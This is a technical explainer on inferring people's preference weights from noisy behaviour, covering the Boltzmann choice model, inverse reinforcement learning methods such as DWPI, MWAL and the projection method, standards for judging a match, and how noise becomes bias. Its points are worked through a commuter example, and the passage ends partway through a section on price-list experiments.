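# Can preferences inferred from noisy or inconsistent behaviour be trusted?

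## What does it mean for an inferred preference to match the true one?

Preference inference means working out what a person wants from what they do. It exists because many machines need preferences expressed as numbers, which people find hard to provide. A portfolio manager may know that she cares more about profit than about risk without knowing whether profit deserves a weight of 0.7 or 0.8. Lu, Mannion and Mason give this example in *Inferring Preferences from Demonstrations in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) and warn that a small error in the stated weight can lead to a very different course of action. An algorithm that could recover the weights from her past trades would save her from having to guess them.

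Several kinds of system infer preferences from behaviour. In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), an algorithm uses a record of an expert's decisions to infer the reward function, the numerical goal behind them. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers use to tune chatbots, relies on human judgements about which of two answers is better. With either method, the inferred preference may differ from the person's own. How much the difference matters depends on what counts as a match, and the obvious standards conflict even in an example with three options.

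### Objectives, weights and policies

An objective is one of the things a person cares about, expressed as a score. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) describes a reservoir with a hydroelectric plant. Its operators want more energy, fewer irrigation shortfalls and a lower risk of floods, but they cannot get the best result on all three at once.

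A preference vector gives each objective a non-negative weight for how much it matters to the person, and the weights sum to 1. In *Promptable Behaviors*, Hwang, Weihs and colleagues (2023) imagine a robot that searches a house at midnight while a child sleeps. With the weights in the order time efficiency, exploration, safety, they suggest (0, 0.3, 0.7) for this case and (1, 0, 0) for an owner in a hurry. To calculate an outcome's utility for a person, we multiply its score on each objective by that person's weight for the objective and add the results.

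A policy is a rule that determines which action an agent takes in each situation. Following a policy over many runs gives an average total reward for each objective, with later rewards usually counting for less. So a person who compares policies is in effect comparing short lists of numbers, one for each objective, and a toy example made of such lists leaves out less than one might expect.

A demonstration is a recorded choice or sequence of actions. A behavioural model is an assumed rule for how preferences produce behaviour. The simplest such rule is that the person always takes the option with the highest utility.

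### Three ways to get to work

Suppose a commuter scores three travel options on speed and cheapness, giving weight w to speed and 1 − w to cheapness.

| Option | Scores | Utility | Best when |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (taxi) | (10, 0) | 10w | w is above 2/3 (0.67) |
| B (bus) | (7, 6) | 7w + 6(1 − w) = 6 + w | w is between 4/11 and 2/3 |
| C (walking) | (0, 10) | 10(1 − w) = 10 − 10w | w is below 4/11 (0.36) |

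We get the last column by setting pairs of utilities equal. B and C tie when 6 + w = 10 − 10w, which gives w = 4/11. A and B tie when 10w = 6 + w, which gives w = 2/3. A and C tie at w = 0.5, but B has higher utility than both there, so their tie never affects a choice.

Each range in the table is a policy region, a set of preference vectors for which the same policy is best. The borders between regions are at 4/11 and 2/3. The three utilities are straight lines when plotted against w, and the best available utility follows whichever line is highest, with a kink at each border. *Sample-Efficient Multi-Objective Learning via Generalized Policy Improvement Prioritization* (Alegre, Bazzan and colleagues, 2023) defines corner weights as the weights at the vertices of the area on or above all the lines. Here the corner weights are the two borders, 4/11 and 2/3, and the two ends, 0 and 1. With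 three or more objectives, the borders become lines or surfaces, and the corner weights are the points where they meet each other or the edge of the weight space.

The regions of weights that lead to the same policy can differ in size. Lu and colleagues test their method on the game Convex Deep Sea Treasure, in which an agent weighs travel time against the value of ten treasures, and each treasure is the target of a different policy. Across most of the weight range, the agent goes to one of two treasures. The regions in the middle are so narrow that a slight change in weight sends it to a different treasure.

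All of this assumes that a weighted sum can represent the commuter's preferences. Suppose there is a fourth way to work that scores (4, 7). A commuter who insists on at least 7 for cheapness, and then wants as much speed as she can get, would take it. Yet no value of w makes it the best option, so no preference vector can explain her choice. Hayes and colleagues note that some human preferences do not fit a linear utility, and that people change their minds. Hwang and colleagues assume that preferences stay constant and that a vector captures them, which is normal practice. *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning* (2026) calls linear preference "ubiquitous" in the field despite its limits, and defends it as simple to compute and easy to read.

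### A model of noisy choice

People do not always take their best option. The standard model of their errors makes the probability of choosing an option proportional to exp(β × utility). Written out:

P(option) = exp(β × utility of that option) ÷ the sum of exp(β × utility) over all options

The number β is the choice precision. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows their choices get closer to error-free. Researchers call this the Boltzmann model, and they call a person who follows it Boltzmann-rational. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) note in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* that the model is widely used in psychology, economics and AI.

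Take a commuter with w = 0.7 and β = 1. Her utilities are 7 for A, 6.7 for B and 3 for C. The exponentials come to about 1,097, 812 and 20, so she takes the taxi 57% of the time, the bus 42% and walks 1%. Raise β to 10 and she takes the taxi 95% of the time. (β has no meaning apart from the scale of the scores. Doubling every score has exactly the same effect as doubling β.)

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) gives one derivation of the exponential form. Suppose the person perceives each utility with a random disturbance added, then picks whichever option looks best. If the disturbances follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, the choice probabilities take this form. The survey also mentions Luce's axiom of choice, under which adding or removing other options doesn't change the odds between two options. The model satisfies this axiom, so the commuter's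 odds of choosing a taxi over a bus are 1.35 to 1 whether or not walking is possible. Jeon and colleagues derive the same formula differently. They consider a person whose choices are, on average, within some slack of the best, and show that the Boltzmann distribution is the one that makes the fewest further assumptions about such a person. More slack means a lower β.

The Boltzmann model makes mistakes common when they lose little utility and rare when they lose a lot. Taking the bus is 0.3 units worse than our commuter's best option and happens on 42% of days, while walking is 4 units worse and almost never happens. That seems a reasonable picture of carelessness, but it is a poor picture of other failings. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that the model describes an inability to optimise and does not account for learning. With β fixed, the commuter errs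 as often on her thousandth trip as on her first. In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) object to the usual practice of fixing β because it treats every departure from the person's real preferences as uniform random noise, when some departures are systematic.

### Running the model backwards

A behavioural model predicts choices from preferences, and Bayes' rule inverts it to infer preferences from choices. The probability of a preference vector after a choice is proportional to its prior probability times the model's probability of that choice given that vector.

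Suppose w can only be 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7, all equally likely at the start, and β = 1. The commuter takes the taxi. The model gives that choice a probability of 1%, 15% and 57% under the three values. Rescaled to sum to 1, these become the posterior, the updated probability of each value: 2%, 21% and 77%. One taxi ride has nearly eliminated 0.3. One bus ride would have changed the probabilities much less, to 23%, 48% and 29%, because a Boltzmann-rational person takes the bus fairly often under all three values.

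The assumed β matters as much as the data. If β is assumed to be 0, choices carry no information, so the posterior never changes. As β approaches infinity, Jeon and colleagues show, a choice becomes a hard constraint, requiring the chosen option to score at least as well as every alternative. A taxi ride then means 10w ≥ 6 + w and 10w ≥ 10 − 10w, which together give w ≥ 2/3. This is A's policy region, including its border. But if the commuter really has w = 0.7 and β = 1, she takes the bus on 42% of days, and her first bus ride would lead an algorithm that assumed error-free choice to rule out her true weight permanently. This gap between the assumed behavioural model and the person's real behaviour is called misspecification.

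### Three standards of match

So suppose an algorithm has returned a vector. Is it right?

Under the strictest standard, the inferred weight vector must equal the true one or lie within a small distance of it. This is easy to check in a simulation, where the experimenter set the true weights, and much harder with a person, whose true weights are unknown. The standard may also be impossible to meet in principle. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, study cases of partial identifiability, in which several reward functions fit the data equally well even with unlimited data. For example, if a commuter who makes no errors takes the taxi every day for forty years, we can infer only that w is at least 2/3.

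Under a looser standard, an inferred preference matches the true one if it leads to the same behaviour in the setting where the observations were made. The values 0.70 and 0.95 then match because both make the taxi the best option, even though they are far apart on the first standard. The values 0.66 and 0.67 differ by only 0.01 but don't match, because the bus is better at 0.66 (6.66 against 6.60) and the taxi is better at 0.67 (6.70 against 6.67).

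A commuter who always chose the best option would take the taxi every day whether w was 0.70 or 0.95, so her choices could not distinguish the two values. If she instead chose noisily, with β = 1, she would take the taxi on 57% of days at w = 0.70 and on 93% of days at w = 0.95. The frequency of her mistakes over a long enough record would then show which value was right, provided that the noise model is correct.

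The remaining standard is whether the inferred preference gives good results in a new setting. This is often the standard that matters, because people seldom infer preferences only to reproduce choices they have already seen. Suppose a shared taxi, option D, becomes available, with scores of (9, 4) and a utility of 4 + 5w. It beats the bus when w is above 0.5 and loses to the private taxi when w is above 0.8. The commuters at 0.70 and 0.95 used to choose alike, but now the first switches to D while the second stays with A. Those at 0.66 and 0.67, who disagreed before, both take D.

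Skalse and colleagues give a general condition for when ambiguity is harmless. Let f map a reward function to the observed data, and let g map it to whatever the user wants to compute. The data suffice if any two reward functions with the same value of f also have the same value of g. If f gives the error-free choice among A, B and C and g gives that same choice, the condition holds trivially. If g instead gives the choice among A, B, C and D, the condition fails, and 0.70 and 0.95 are the counterexample. Whether an inferred vector is good enough therefore depends on its intended use as well as on the vector and the data.

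A new option set also puts borders in new places, which can help narrow the estimate of w. An error-free commuter who took A from the old set and takes D from the new one has a w between 2/3 and 0.8, a much narrower range than either choice gives alone. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020) take this idea much further in theory. In *Value Alignment Verification*, they prove that a person who can design the test environments needs to observe a robot in only two of them to verify that it shares her values across an infinite family of environments. Real commuters' choices, however, are not made in environments designed for testing.

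Brown and colleagues also measure a match by how much value is lost to a mismatch. A policy is ε-value aligned if, from every state, its value under the person's true reward function is within ε of the best achievable. Suppose the true weight is 0.67 and a machine, working from 0.66, books the bus. The choice is wrong, but the loss is 0.03. If the true weight is 0.70 and a machine working from 0.95 books the private taxi when D is available, the commuter gets 7 instead of 7.5. That is a loss of 0.5, from an inference that looked perfect in the old setting.

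Errors near a border therefore cause little loss as long as the options stay the same, but not necessarily when the options change. A theorem by Diederik Roijers, which Alegre and colleagues use to decide what to train on next, implies that the largest possible gain from options missing from a set occurs at one of the set's corner weights. For example, option D's advantage over the old options is 0.5 at w = 0.70 and peaks at 0.67 at w = 2/3, the old border between bus and taxi.

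### Policy equivalence

Lu and colleagues formalise the behavioural standard and use it to evaluate their algorithm, DWPI, which trains a neural network to map demonstrations to preference vectors. They compare two policies by taking a set of demonstrations from each and measuring the distance between the sets with a metric d. The policies are equivalent under d if the distance is 0, and δ-equivalent if it is at most δ, a threshold chosen in advance. One option they suggest for d is the mean squared error between the total rewards.

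An inferred preference vector can differ from the true one and still be acceptable, for two reasons. First, if both vectors lead to the same outcome, the difference doesn't matter for the task. In Convex Deep Sea Treasure, where the borders between regions are known, an inference therefore counts as correct if it falls in the same region as the true vector. Inferences can score perfectly on this measure and still have large errors in the weights. Second, a demonstrator who makes occasional mistakes produces totals that match no optimal policy exactly, so requiring zero distance would mark good inferences as failures. The tolerance δ allows for this.

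The commuter example shows how the tolerance δ works. With w = 0.70 and β = 1, her trips average (8.63, 2.63). The mean squared error between this average and option A is 4.4, compared with 7.0 for option B. With δ = 5, her record is equivalent only to A, which is correct. With δ = 8, it is equivalent to both, so the test no longer distinguishes them. To prevent this, Lu and colleagues require δ to be small enough to keep policies from different regions distinct.

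That requirement is harder to meet near a border than it sounds. A commuter with w = 0.66 and the same β averages (8.29, 3.22). With δ = 5, her record is equivalent to B but not to A. The two commuters' records are only 0.23 apart, so they are equivalent to each other, although A and B, which are 22.5 apart, are not. Unlike ordinary equivalence, δ-equivalence is not transitive, so the verdict near a border can depend on which pair of records one compares.

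This measure also differs from the one that Brown and colleagues use. Lu and colleagues recognise that an inferred vector can be very close to the true one and still fall on the wrong side of a border, and for tasks whose borders are unknown they compare the rewards that the two vectors produce. For 0.66 and 0.67, that comparison gives an error of 22.5, as large as for any other confusion of bus and taxi, although the commuter's actual loss is only 0.03. The error of 22.5 is the relevant figure for predicting what she will do, and the loss of 0.03 is the relevant one for serving her well.

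All three standards take for granted that there is a true vector to compare with. Horter and colleagues say so openly: they assume that people hold true preferences which bias can obscure, an assumption that looks less safe when a person's choices contradict each other. Granting it, an inferred vector can still go wrong in four ways:

- **Random noise:** the commuter at w = 0.7 and β = 1 takes something other than her best option on 43% of days, so a short record can easily point to the wrong region.
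- **Boundaries:** next to a border an error of 0.01 flips the choice, while far from one, as between 0.70 and 1, very different weights lead to the same choice.
- **Mixture:** if two error-free commuters with weights of 0.2 and 0.9 share an account, the record contains only walks and taxis, yet the average of their weights, 0.55, makes the bus best.
- **Bias:** a commuter with w = 0.6 who always counts cheapness at half its value will take the taxi every day, though the bus would serve her better, and each further day of data makes an algorithm that assumes only random noise more confident in the wrong answer.

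## How do algorithms get from behaviour to a preference vector?

In the commuter example we could calculate what each weight would lead to because there were only three options, but in most tasks we can't. To find out how a household robot with weights (0, 0.3, 0.7) will move through a particular house, we have to train a robot with those weights and watch it. So an algorithm that infers preferences needs a way to predict behaviour from weights, which usually means training agents, and a way to use those predictions to infer weights from behaviour. Existing methods differ in how much training they need and in how they handle a demonstrator's mistakes.

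### Searching for weights that reproduce the behaviour

The most direct approach is to guess a preference vector and test it, as in the projection method that Akiko Ikenaga and Sachiyo Arai proposed in 2018. As Lu and colleagues describe it, the algorithm picks a vector at random, trains an agent from scratch with it, and compares the agent's returns (its total reward on each objective) with the demonstrator's. It tries other vectors until the returns agree.

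Suppose our commuter takes the taxi every day, so her returns are (10, 0) per trip. A guess of w = 0.2 produces an agent that walks, with returns of (0, 10). A guess of 0.5 produces one that takes the bus, with returns of (7, 6). A guess of 0.9 produces one that takes the taxi, which matches her returns, so the search stops and reports 0.9. If the algorithm had tried 0.7 before 0.9, it would have reported 0.7. It finds the right policy region, but the weight it reports within that region depends on which guesses it happens to try.

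The larger problem is the amount of computation required. With weights in steps of 0.1, there are 11 preference vectors for two objectives and 1,001 for five, and the algorithm must do a separate training run for each vector it tries.

Naoya Takayama and Arai replaced the random guesses with directed ones in 2022. Their method uses multiplicative weights apprenticeship learning (MWAL). After training an agent, the algorithm updates each weight as follows:

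new weight = old weight × (1 + √(2 ln k ÷ N))^(−(agent's return − demonstrator's return))

Here k is the number of objectives, N is the number of iterations, and both returns are for the objective whose weight is being updated. If the agent gets more of an objective than the demonstrator did, the weight on that objective must have been too high, so it shrinks. If the agent gets less, the weight grows.

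With k = 2 and N = 50, the number in brackets is 1.167. For the taxi-taking commuter, the algorithm starts at w = 0.5, and the agent takes the bus. The agent falls 3 short of her on speed and exceeds her by 6 on cheapness, so the rule multiplies the speed weight by 1.59 and the cheapness weight by 0.40. Rescaling the weights to sum to 1 gives w = 0.80. The next agent takes the taxi, its returns match hers, and the weights stop changing. The algorithm needed one update instead of several guesses, but 0.80 is still only the point where it happened to enter the region.

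Mistakes are a bigger problem for this rule. The noisy commuter with w = 0.7 and β = 1 has average returns of (8.63, 2.63), which no error-free agent would produce. The rule raises w when the agent takes the bus, because the agent is then slower than she is, and lowers w when the agent takes the taxi, because it then spends more than she does. Starting from 0.5, w moves to 0.68, 0.54, 0.72 and 0.58, and it never settles. Smaller steps would narrow the swings around 2/3, the value at which an error-free agent switches between bus and taxi. That happens to be close to this commuter's true w, but the rule would also end up around 2/3 for a commuter with w = 0.9, who takes the bus on 11% of days.

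The projection method is less fragile here because it tries many vectors and can keep the one whose returns come closest to the commuter's average. That average is closer to the taxi agent's returns than to the bus agent's, so the search would end in the correct region. Lu and colleagues ran both methods on noisy demonstrations and also found that the projection method was fairly robust, though slow, while MWAL was brittle.

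Convex hull value iteration, an older approach published by Leon Barrett and Srini Narayanan in 2008, handles mistakes even worse. It learns the value of every action for every preference vector, turns each observed action into a constraint on the weights, and keeps the vectors that satisfy all the constraints. After our commuter takes one taxi and one bus, only w = 2/3 satisfies them, and a single walk then rules that out too.

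### Choosing the weights that make the actions most likely

These difficulties come from comparing an imperfect person with an agent that makes no errors. Hwang and colleagues instead compare the person with a policy that gives a probability to every action, and they train that policy only once.

Their policy controls a simulated robot that looks for objects in houses, and its input includes the preference vector. For each training episode, the program draws a random vector and uses it to weight the rewards. After 130 million training steps in 10,000 houses, the policy can act on any vector over five objectives: time efficiency, path efficiency, house exploration, object exploration and safety. The researchers then freeze the policy.

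To infer a person's preferences from a demonstration, they search for the vector w that minimises this loss:

L(w) = −Σ log π(aₜ | sₜ; w)

Here π(aₜ | sₜ; w) is the probability that the policy with weights w takes the person's action aₜ in state sₜ. A low loss means the recorded actions are probable under w. The program runs gradient descent on w from several starting vectors, including one with equal weights, and averages the final vectors. This is fast because it adjusts only five numbers and does not retrain the policy.

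Suppose the commuter takes the taxi six times and the bus four times. Under the Boltzmann model with β = 1, the weight that makes this record most likely is about 0.72. MWAL's weight would have swung back and forth across the border, but the Boltzmann model treats the proportion of bus rides as evidence of how far she is from it. The method is weaker on short records. After a single taxi ride, the most likely weight is 1, because raising w always makes the taxi more probable.

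In the robot task, the probabilities come from the trained policy, so the algorithm in effect models the person as a robot. If people hesitate or look around in ways that the robot doesn't, the algorithm has to fit those actions by changing the weights.

Hwang and colleagues tested the method on real people, who steered the robot in scenarios such as the midnight search or being late for a meeting. From one demonstration, the inferred weights had a cosine similarity of 0.707 with weights that human experts had assigned to the scenario. (Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they have no objective in common.)

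That similarity is hard to interpret without a baseline. In the examples the researchers wrote for a language model, a typical expert answer puts 0.6 on one objective and 0.1 on each of the other four. Equal weights on all five, which require no demonstration, also have a similarity of 0.707 with a vector of that form. The inferred weights were the least concentrated of any method in the study. Hwang and colleagues suggest this is because several similar vectors can produce the same trajectory, and averaging the end points of several searches would flatten the result further.

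They also had each participant read a scenario and watch two runs of the robot, one made with the weights inferred for that scenario and one with the weights for another. When the weights came from demonstrations, participants preferred the run meant for the scenario 55.6% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The reference weights came from experts, not from the demonstrators, so a demonstrator's sincere disagreement with the experts about what urgency requires would count as an error.

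Comparisons did better than demonstrations. The researchers showed people two groups of two runs, each group made with its own weights, and asked which group suited the scenario. Each answer rules out part of the weight space, and the program then picks the most likely vector from what remains. After 25 questions the similarity was 0.935, and participants preferred the intended run 65% of the time. When the questions compared single runs instead of groups, the similarity was only 0.358 after 50 questions and took 500 to reach 0.897. It is hard to infer the weights from one run, and a second run with the same weights makes the difference between the groups easier to see.

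### Learning the reverse map

DWPI, the algorithm of Lu and colleagues (the name stands for dynamic weight-based preference inference), treats inference as a regression problem. The idea is to generate a large number of demonstrations whose weights are known and to train a neural network to recover the weights. It works in four steps:

1. The researchers train an agent that can act on any preference vector. In Deep Sea Treasure this is a collection of tables, one for each weight on a grid with steps of 0.01, that record the value of every action. In larger games it is a single neural network that takes the preference vector as an additional input.
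2. The agent plays the game with every vector on the grid, and the program stores its returns. Half of the demonstrations are optimal. For the other half, the program ranks the available actions by value, discards all but the best few, and samples one of those from a Boltzmann distribution over their values.
3. The researchers train a second network on these pairs, with the returns as input and the weights as output, so as to minimise the mean squared error of the weights.
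4. To infer a preference, they average a demonstrator's returns over 100 demonstrations and pass the average through the second network once.

The second step is meant to produce believable mistakes. Lu and colleagues argue that a demonstrator who picks the second- or third-best action is more like a real person than one who occasionally acts at random. After training, inferring a new demonstrator's preferences takes almost no computation, whereas the projection method and MWAL have to train new agents for every new demonstrator.

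Besides Deep Sea Treasure, the experiments used two games with more objectives. In Traffic, the agent collects two items near a road and has five objectives: saving steps, collecting items, obeying traffic rules, avoiding collisions and not hitting walls. In Item Gathering, the agent shares a grid with a second agent that pursues only red items, and one of the first agent's six objectives is the second agent's success. A competitive agent gives that objective a negative weight.

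Lu and colleagues implemented the two older methods themselves and gave all three the same mixture of half optimal and half sub-optimal demonstrations.

| Game | Measure | DWPI against the projection method | DWPI against MWAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Sea Treasure | Share of inferences in the right region | 100%, which is 20% higher | 100%, which is 42% higher |
| Traffic | Error in returns | 94.91% lower | 98.12% lower |
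| Item Gathering | Error in returns | 75.24% lower | 75% lower |

DWPI was also faster in every game, even with its training time included. It needed 94.83% less time than the projection method in Deep Sea Treasure, and its smallest time saving was 49.85%, compared with MWAL in Item Gathering.

In Deep Sea Treasure, the older methods did worst in the narrow regions in the middle, where an error of 0.02 or 0.03 in the treasure weight is often enough to land on the wrong treasure. Six of the ten regions lie between weights of 0.06 and 0.20, according to the boundaries Lu and colleagues list in a first version of the work from 2023. Another region runs from 0.51 to 1.0. Because the test covers every weight on the grid, an algorithm that ignored the demonstrations and always answered 0.75 would score about 50%. If the 42% in the table means percentage points, MWAL scored 58%, which is not much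 better.

### What DWPI's perfect score measures

Lu and colleagues support the method with a proof of correctness based on the universal approximation theorem. Under this theorem, a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function on a closed, bounded set as closely as one likes. If a continuous function maps returns to preference vectors, some network can therefore approximate it.

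The proof's premise fails because demonstrators with treasure weights of 0.51 and 1.0 go to the same treasure and get the same returns, so no function of the returns can give the right weight for both. (The proof also assumes that weights are non-negative and sum to 1, which isn't true of the competitive agent in Item Gathering.) When many weights share one input, their average has the lowest expected squared error, so a network trained on squared error learns to output roughly that average. The 2023 results show this. DWPI inferred 0.75 for demonstrators anywhere in the region from 0.51 to 1.0, 0.42 for the region from 0.34 to 0.50, and 0.26 for the region from 0.21 to 0.33, all within 0.01 of the midpoints.

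Averaging a region's weights doesn't lower the accuracy score. If utility is a weighted sum and a policy is best at two preference vectors, it is also best at every vector between them, so the average lies inside the region. An estimate of 0.75 therefore counts as correct under policy equivalence for someone whose weight is 1.0.

If we trained DWPI on error-free commuters, with every w equally common, it would infer a w of 0.83 from a record of taxi rides. The record fits every w from 0.67 to 1, but the network's output would not show that range. This matters when the options change. If a shared taxi (option D) became available, a machine using 0.83 would book the wrong taxi for a commuter whose w is 0.7.

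Averaging can also fail in the original setting when noise makes demonstrators from different regions look alike. Suppose a noisy record is equally common among commuters with w = 0.3 and w = 0.7. The estimate that minimises squared error is 0.5, for which the bus is the best choice, although the first group should walk and the second should take a taxi.

Similar averaging may have happened in the 2023 version of Item Gathering. Lu and colleagues tested agents they called cooperative, fair and generous, whose true weights on red items were 0.30, 0.16 and 0.11. DWPI inferred 0.07, 0.09 and 0.09 from optimal demonstrations, and the weights it inferred for the other five objectives were also nearly the same for all three agents. A poorly trained network could produce the same pattern, so it doesn't prove averaging. For the 2024 version, Lu and colleagues report that the inferred weights were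 close to the true ones in all four Item Gathering scenarios.

DWPI's robustness to mistakes is harder to assess, because the same procedure generated the mistakes in training and in testing. Half the demonstrations were sub-optimal in both, and in Deep Sea Treasure the test weights were the same as the training weights. So the network had already learned how this kind of mistake changes the returns. Suppose a regression is trained on commuters with β = 1 and then applied to a more careful commuter with w = 0.7 and β = 3. She takes the taxi on 71% of days, and the regression infers a weight of about 0.77, because at β = 1 only someone with a stronger taste for speed would take the taxi that often. Testing DWPI on a different kind of error from the one it was trained on would show how much this matters. Lu and colleagues have changed the kind of error between versions (in 2023 it was one or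 two unnecessary steps), but they trained and tested on the same kind each time.

The test is easier than real use in two other ways. The program discards the worst actions before sampling, so the simulated demonstrator never makes a serious mistake. Averaging 100 demonstrations also removes most of the random variation, while a real user might provide three or four.

The size of DWPI's lead also depends on how its competitors are tuned. In the 2023 version of Traffic, MWAL put at least 99% of the weight on saving steps for all four types of driver, even with optimal demonstrations. In 2024 it recovered the general shape of the preferences. When a baseline varies this much, a percentage improvement over it is a poor guide to the absolute error.

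Lu and colleagues did test one design choice, summarising a demonstration by its returns. They instead gave the network the number of times the agent had visited each square, and repeated the evaluation with five random seeds. Returns worked better in Deep Sea Treasure, visits worked better in Traffic, and the two were about equal in Item Gathering. Their explanation is that luck affects returns more than it affects routes. A cautious driver and a reckless one may both have one collision, but they will have driven in different places.

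No human took part in any of these experiments. Both versions name real human demonstrations as future work.

### Recent work on comparisons

Research from 2025 and 2026 has paid more attention to comparisons between trajectories, and some of it solves a different problem from DWPI. Mu, Luan and Jia (2025), in *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, take the weights as given and learn how much reward each action earns on each objective. A teacher sees two short segments of behaviour together with a preference vector, and says which segment is better for someone with those weights. The algorithm learns these rewards from many such answers, then trains a policy that can act on any vector.

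This is useful when nobody can write down a formula for an objective such as comfort. In tests on an energy storage task and a simulated highway, the resulting policies had a higher average utility than policies trained on the true rewards. But the method treats the preference weights as known and infers the rewards, so the portfolio manager who can't put a number on her preference for profit would have to judge which of two portfolios is better when profit has a weight of exactly 0.7.

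The teacher in these experiments was a program that added up the true rewards of each segment, applied the weights and always chose the segment with the higher total. The theory also assumes that preferences never change and are transitive, so that someone who prefers X to Y and Y to Z also prefers X to Z. Each batch contained 300 pairs, each judged under 10 weight vectors, for a total of 3,000 answers. So the results show that the learning works when it has a large number of perfect answers. Mu and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions may not hold in practice and suggest that later research study non-transitive preferences.

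In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) question whether an expert can always say which of two trajectories is better. They also let the expert answer that the two are equally good, or that they are incomparable because each is better on a different objective. They treat these undecided cases, which researchers commonly discard as failures of the expert, as information about where the objectives conflict.

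Their model scores each possible answer and converts the scores to probabilities with the same exponential formula as the Boltzmann model. The score for "incomparable" rises with the spread of the differences across objectives. Taking the raw scores as the commuter's utilities, her taxi is 3 better than her bus on speed and 6 worse on cheapness. This spread is large, so with plausible parameter values (a conflict sensitivity of 1, an indifference score of 1 and no added tendency to answer "incomparable"), the model predicts that she would answer "incomparable" 99% of the time. A model with a single hidden weight of 0.7 would instead predict a slight preference for the taxi.

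The additional answer makes the learning problem harder. Drago and colleagues prove that with two or more objectives, no model that behaves sensibly in extreme cases has a convex loss, which is a bowl-shaped loss where every downhill path leads to the lowest point. An algorithm can therefore get stuck at a solution that is better than those nearby but may not be the best overall. The paper mainly contributes a formal framework and theoretical guarantees, and its data are comparisons, so it doesn't show how well any method infers preferences from human demonstrations.

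Most of the methods above assume that the person has already combined the objectives into one utility with fixed weights, which the algorithm tries to recover. Drago and colleagues drop that assumption, and their algorithm returns a separate reward for each objective. Someone who wants a machine to act on these rewards still has to choose among policies that are each better on some objective, and the expert's "incomparable" answers provide no weights for that choice.

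## When does random noise distort the inferred preference?

If someone sometimes picks the worse option at random, this does little to distort the inferred preference as long as the algorithm is given the correct error rate. It becomes a problem when the algorithm has to estimate that rate or uses the same rate for everybody.

### Noise of a known form

Suppose our commuter chooses only between the taxi and the bus. The gap between their utilities is 10w − (6 + w) = 9w − 6. Under the Boltzmann model, her choices depend on this gap multiplied by the choice precision β:

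P(taxi) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−β(9w − 6)))

Chance variation can distort an estimate from a short record, but it matters less as the record grows. If her true weight is 0.7 and the algorithm uses the correct β of 1, its estimate of w is typically off by 0.05 after 20 trips, 0.02 after 100 and 0.005 after 2,000.

Her errors can even help, since their rate indicates how far above 2/3 her weight is. If w = 0.7, the estimate is most precise when β is about 8, which means she takes the bus once in twelve trips. At that β, 100 trips give as precise an estimate as 2,000 trips at β = 1. At β = 50, she would take the bus about three times in ten million trips, so in practice the record would show only that w is above 2/3.

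All this relies on people erring more often when two options are close, a relationship psychologists call the psychometric function. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018), in *Time Will Tell*, count it among the most robust findings in psychology. It holds for judgements with a correct answer, such as which of two sounds is louder, and for matters of taste. In 1951 Frederick Mosteller and Philip Nogee found it in gambling. They assumed that a person was indifferent to bets they accepted about half the time, and used those bets to work out how much utility the person got from different sums of money. In the remaining bets, people chose the option with more utility more often when the difference in utility was larger.

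### When the noise level is unknown

Now suppose the commuter takes the taxi 19 times in 20 and the bus once, and we don't know β. The best-fitting weight is the one at which the model's probability equals the observed share, 95%. That means odds of 19 to 1, so:

β(9w − 6) = ln 19 ≈ 2.94, which gives w = (6 + 2.94 ÷ β) ÷ 9

| Assumed β | Best-fitting w |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 0.73 |
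| 10 | 0.70 |
| 100 | 0.67 |

(At β = 0.5 the formula gives 1.32, which is not a possible weight, so an algorithm would have to report 1.)

The record determines only the product of β and the gap. A hurried commuter with w = 1 and β = 1 has a gap of 3, and a careful one with w = 0.7 and β = 10 has a gap of 0.3. The product is 3 for both, so both take the taxi on 95.3% of trips, and a longer record of the same choice can't distinguish them. Adding walking as an option hardly helps, since the hurried commuter would walk about once in 23,000 trips and the careful one practically never.

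The difference matters once the shared taxi (option D) is available. If an algorithm assumes β = 1 for the careful commuter, it infers a weight of 0.99 and books her a private taxi, which leaves her 0.5 units of utility worse off. If it assumes β = 10 for the hurried commuter, it infers 0.70 and books her a shared taxi, which leaves her 1 unit worse off. In general, assuming too low a β pushes the inferred weight away from the border, exaggerating the preference, while assuming too high a β pulls it towards the border.

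The shared taxi can also help us tell the two commuters apart. The gap between the private and the shared taxi is 5w − 4, so the hurried commuter takes the private taxi on 73% of trips and the careful one on fewer than 1%. A few such choices would be enough. With two pairs of options, we have two equations for the two unknowns, β and w. But this works only if β is the same for both pairs, and a person may not compare two taxis as carefully as she compares a taxi with a bus.

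### How a list of choices turns noise into bias

An unknown noise level can also make groups appear to differ in their preferences when they differ only in how many mistakes they make. Several experiments had found that people with lower cognitive ability are more averse to risk. *Risk Aversion Relates to Cognitive Ability* (Andersson, Holm and colleagues, 2016) argues that the design of these experiments may have produced a spurious relation.

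The experiments used price lists, in which a person chooses between a safer and a riskier lottery in each row. In the first of two lists in a 2013 working paper by Andersson and colleagues, the safer lottery always pays 30 or 50 Danish crowns with equal probability. The riskier one pays 5 crowns or a larger sum, which rises from 60 in the first row to 220 in the tenth. The researchers take a higher number of safe choices as a sign of greater risk aversion.

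Someone who cares only about the average payoff should choose the safe lottery twice and then switch. Suppose another person has the same preference, but in each row there is a probability e that she picks at random. She then takes the safe lottery with probability 1 − e/2 in the first two rows and e/2 in the other eight. Her expected count is

2(1 − e/2) + 8(e/2) = 2 + 3e

so she seems to be averse to risk although she isn't. The errors are random, but eight rows give her a chance to err towards safety and only two give her a chance to err towards risk.

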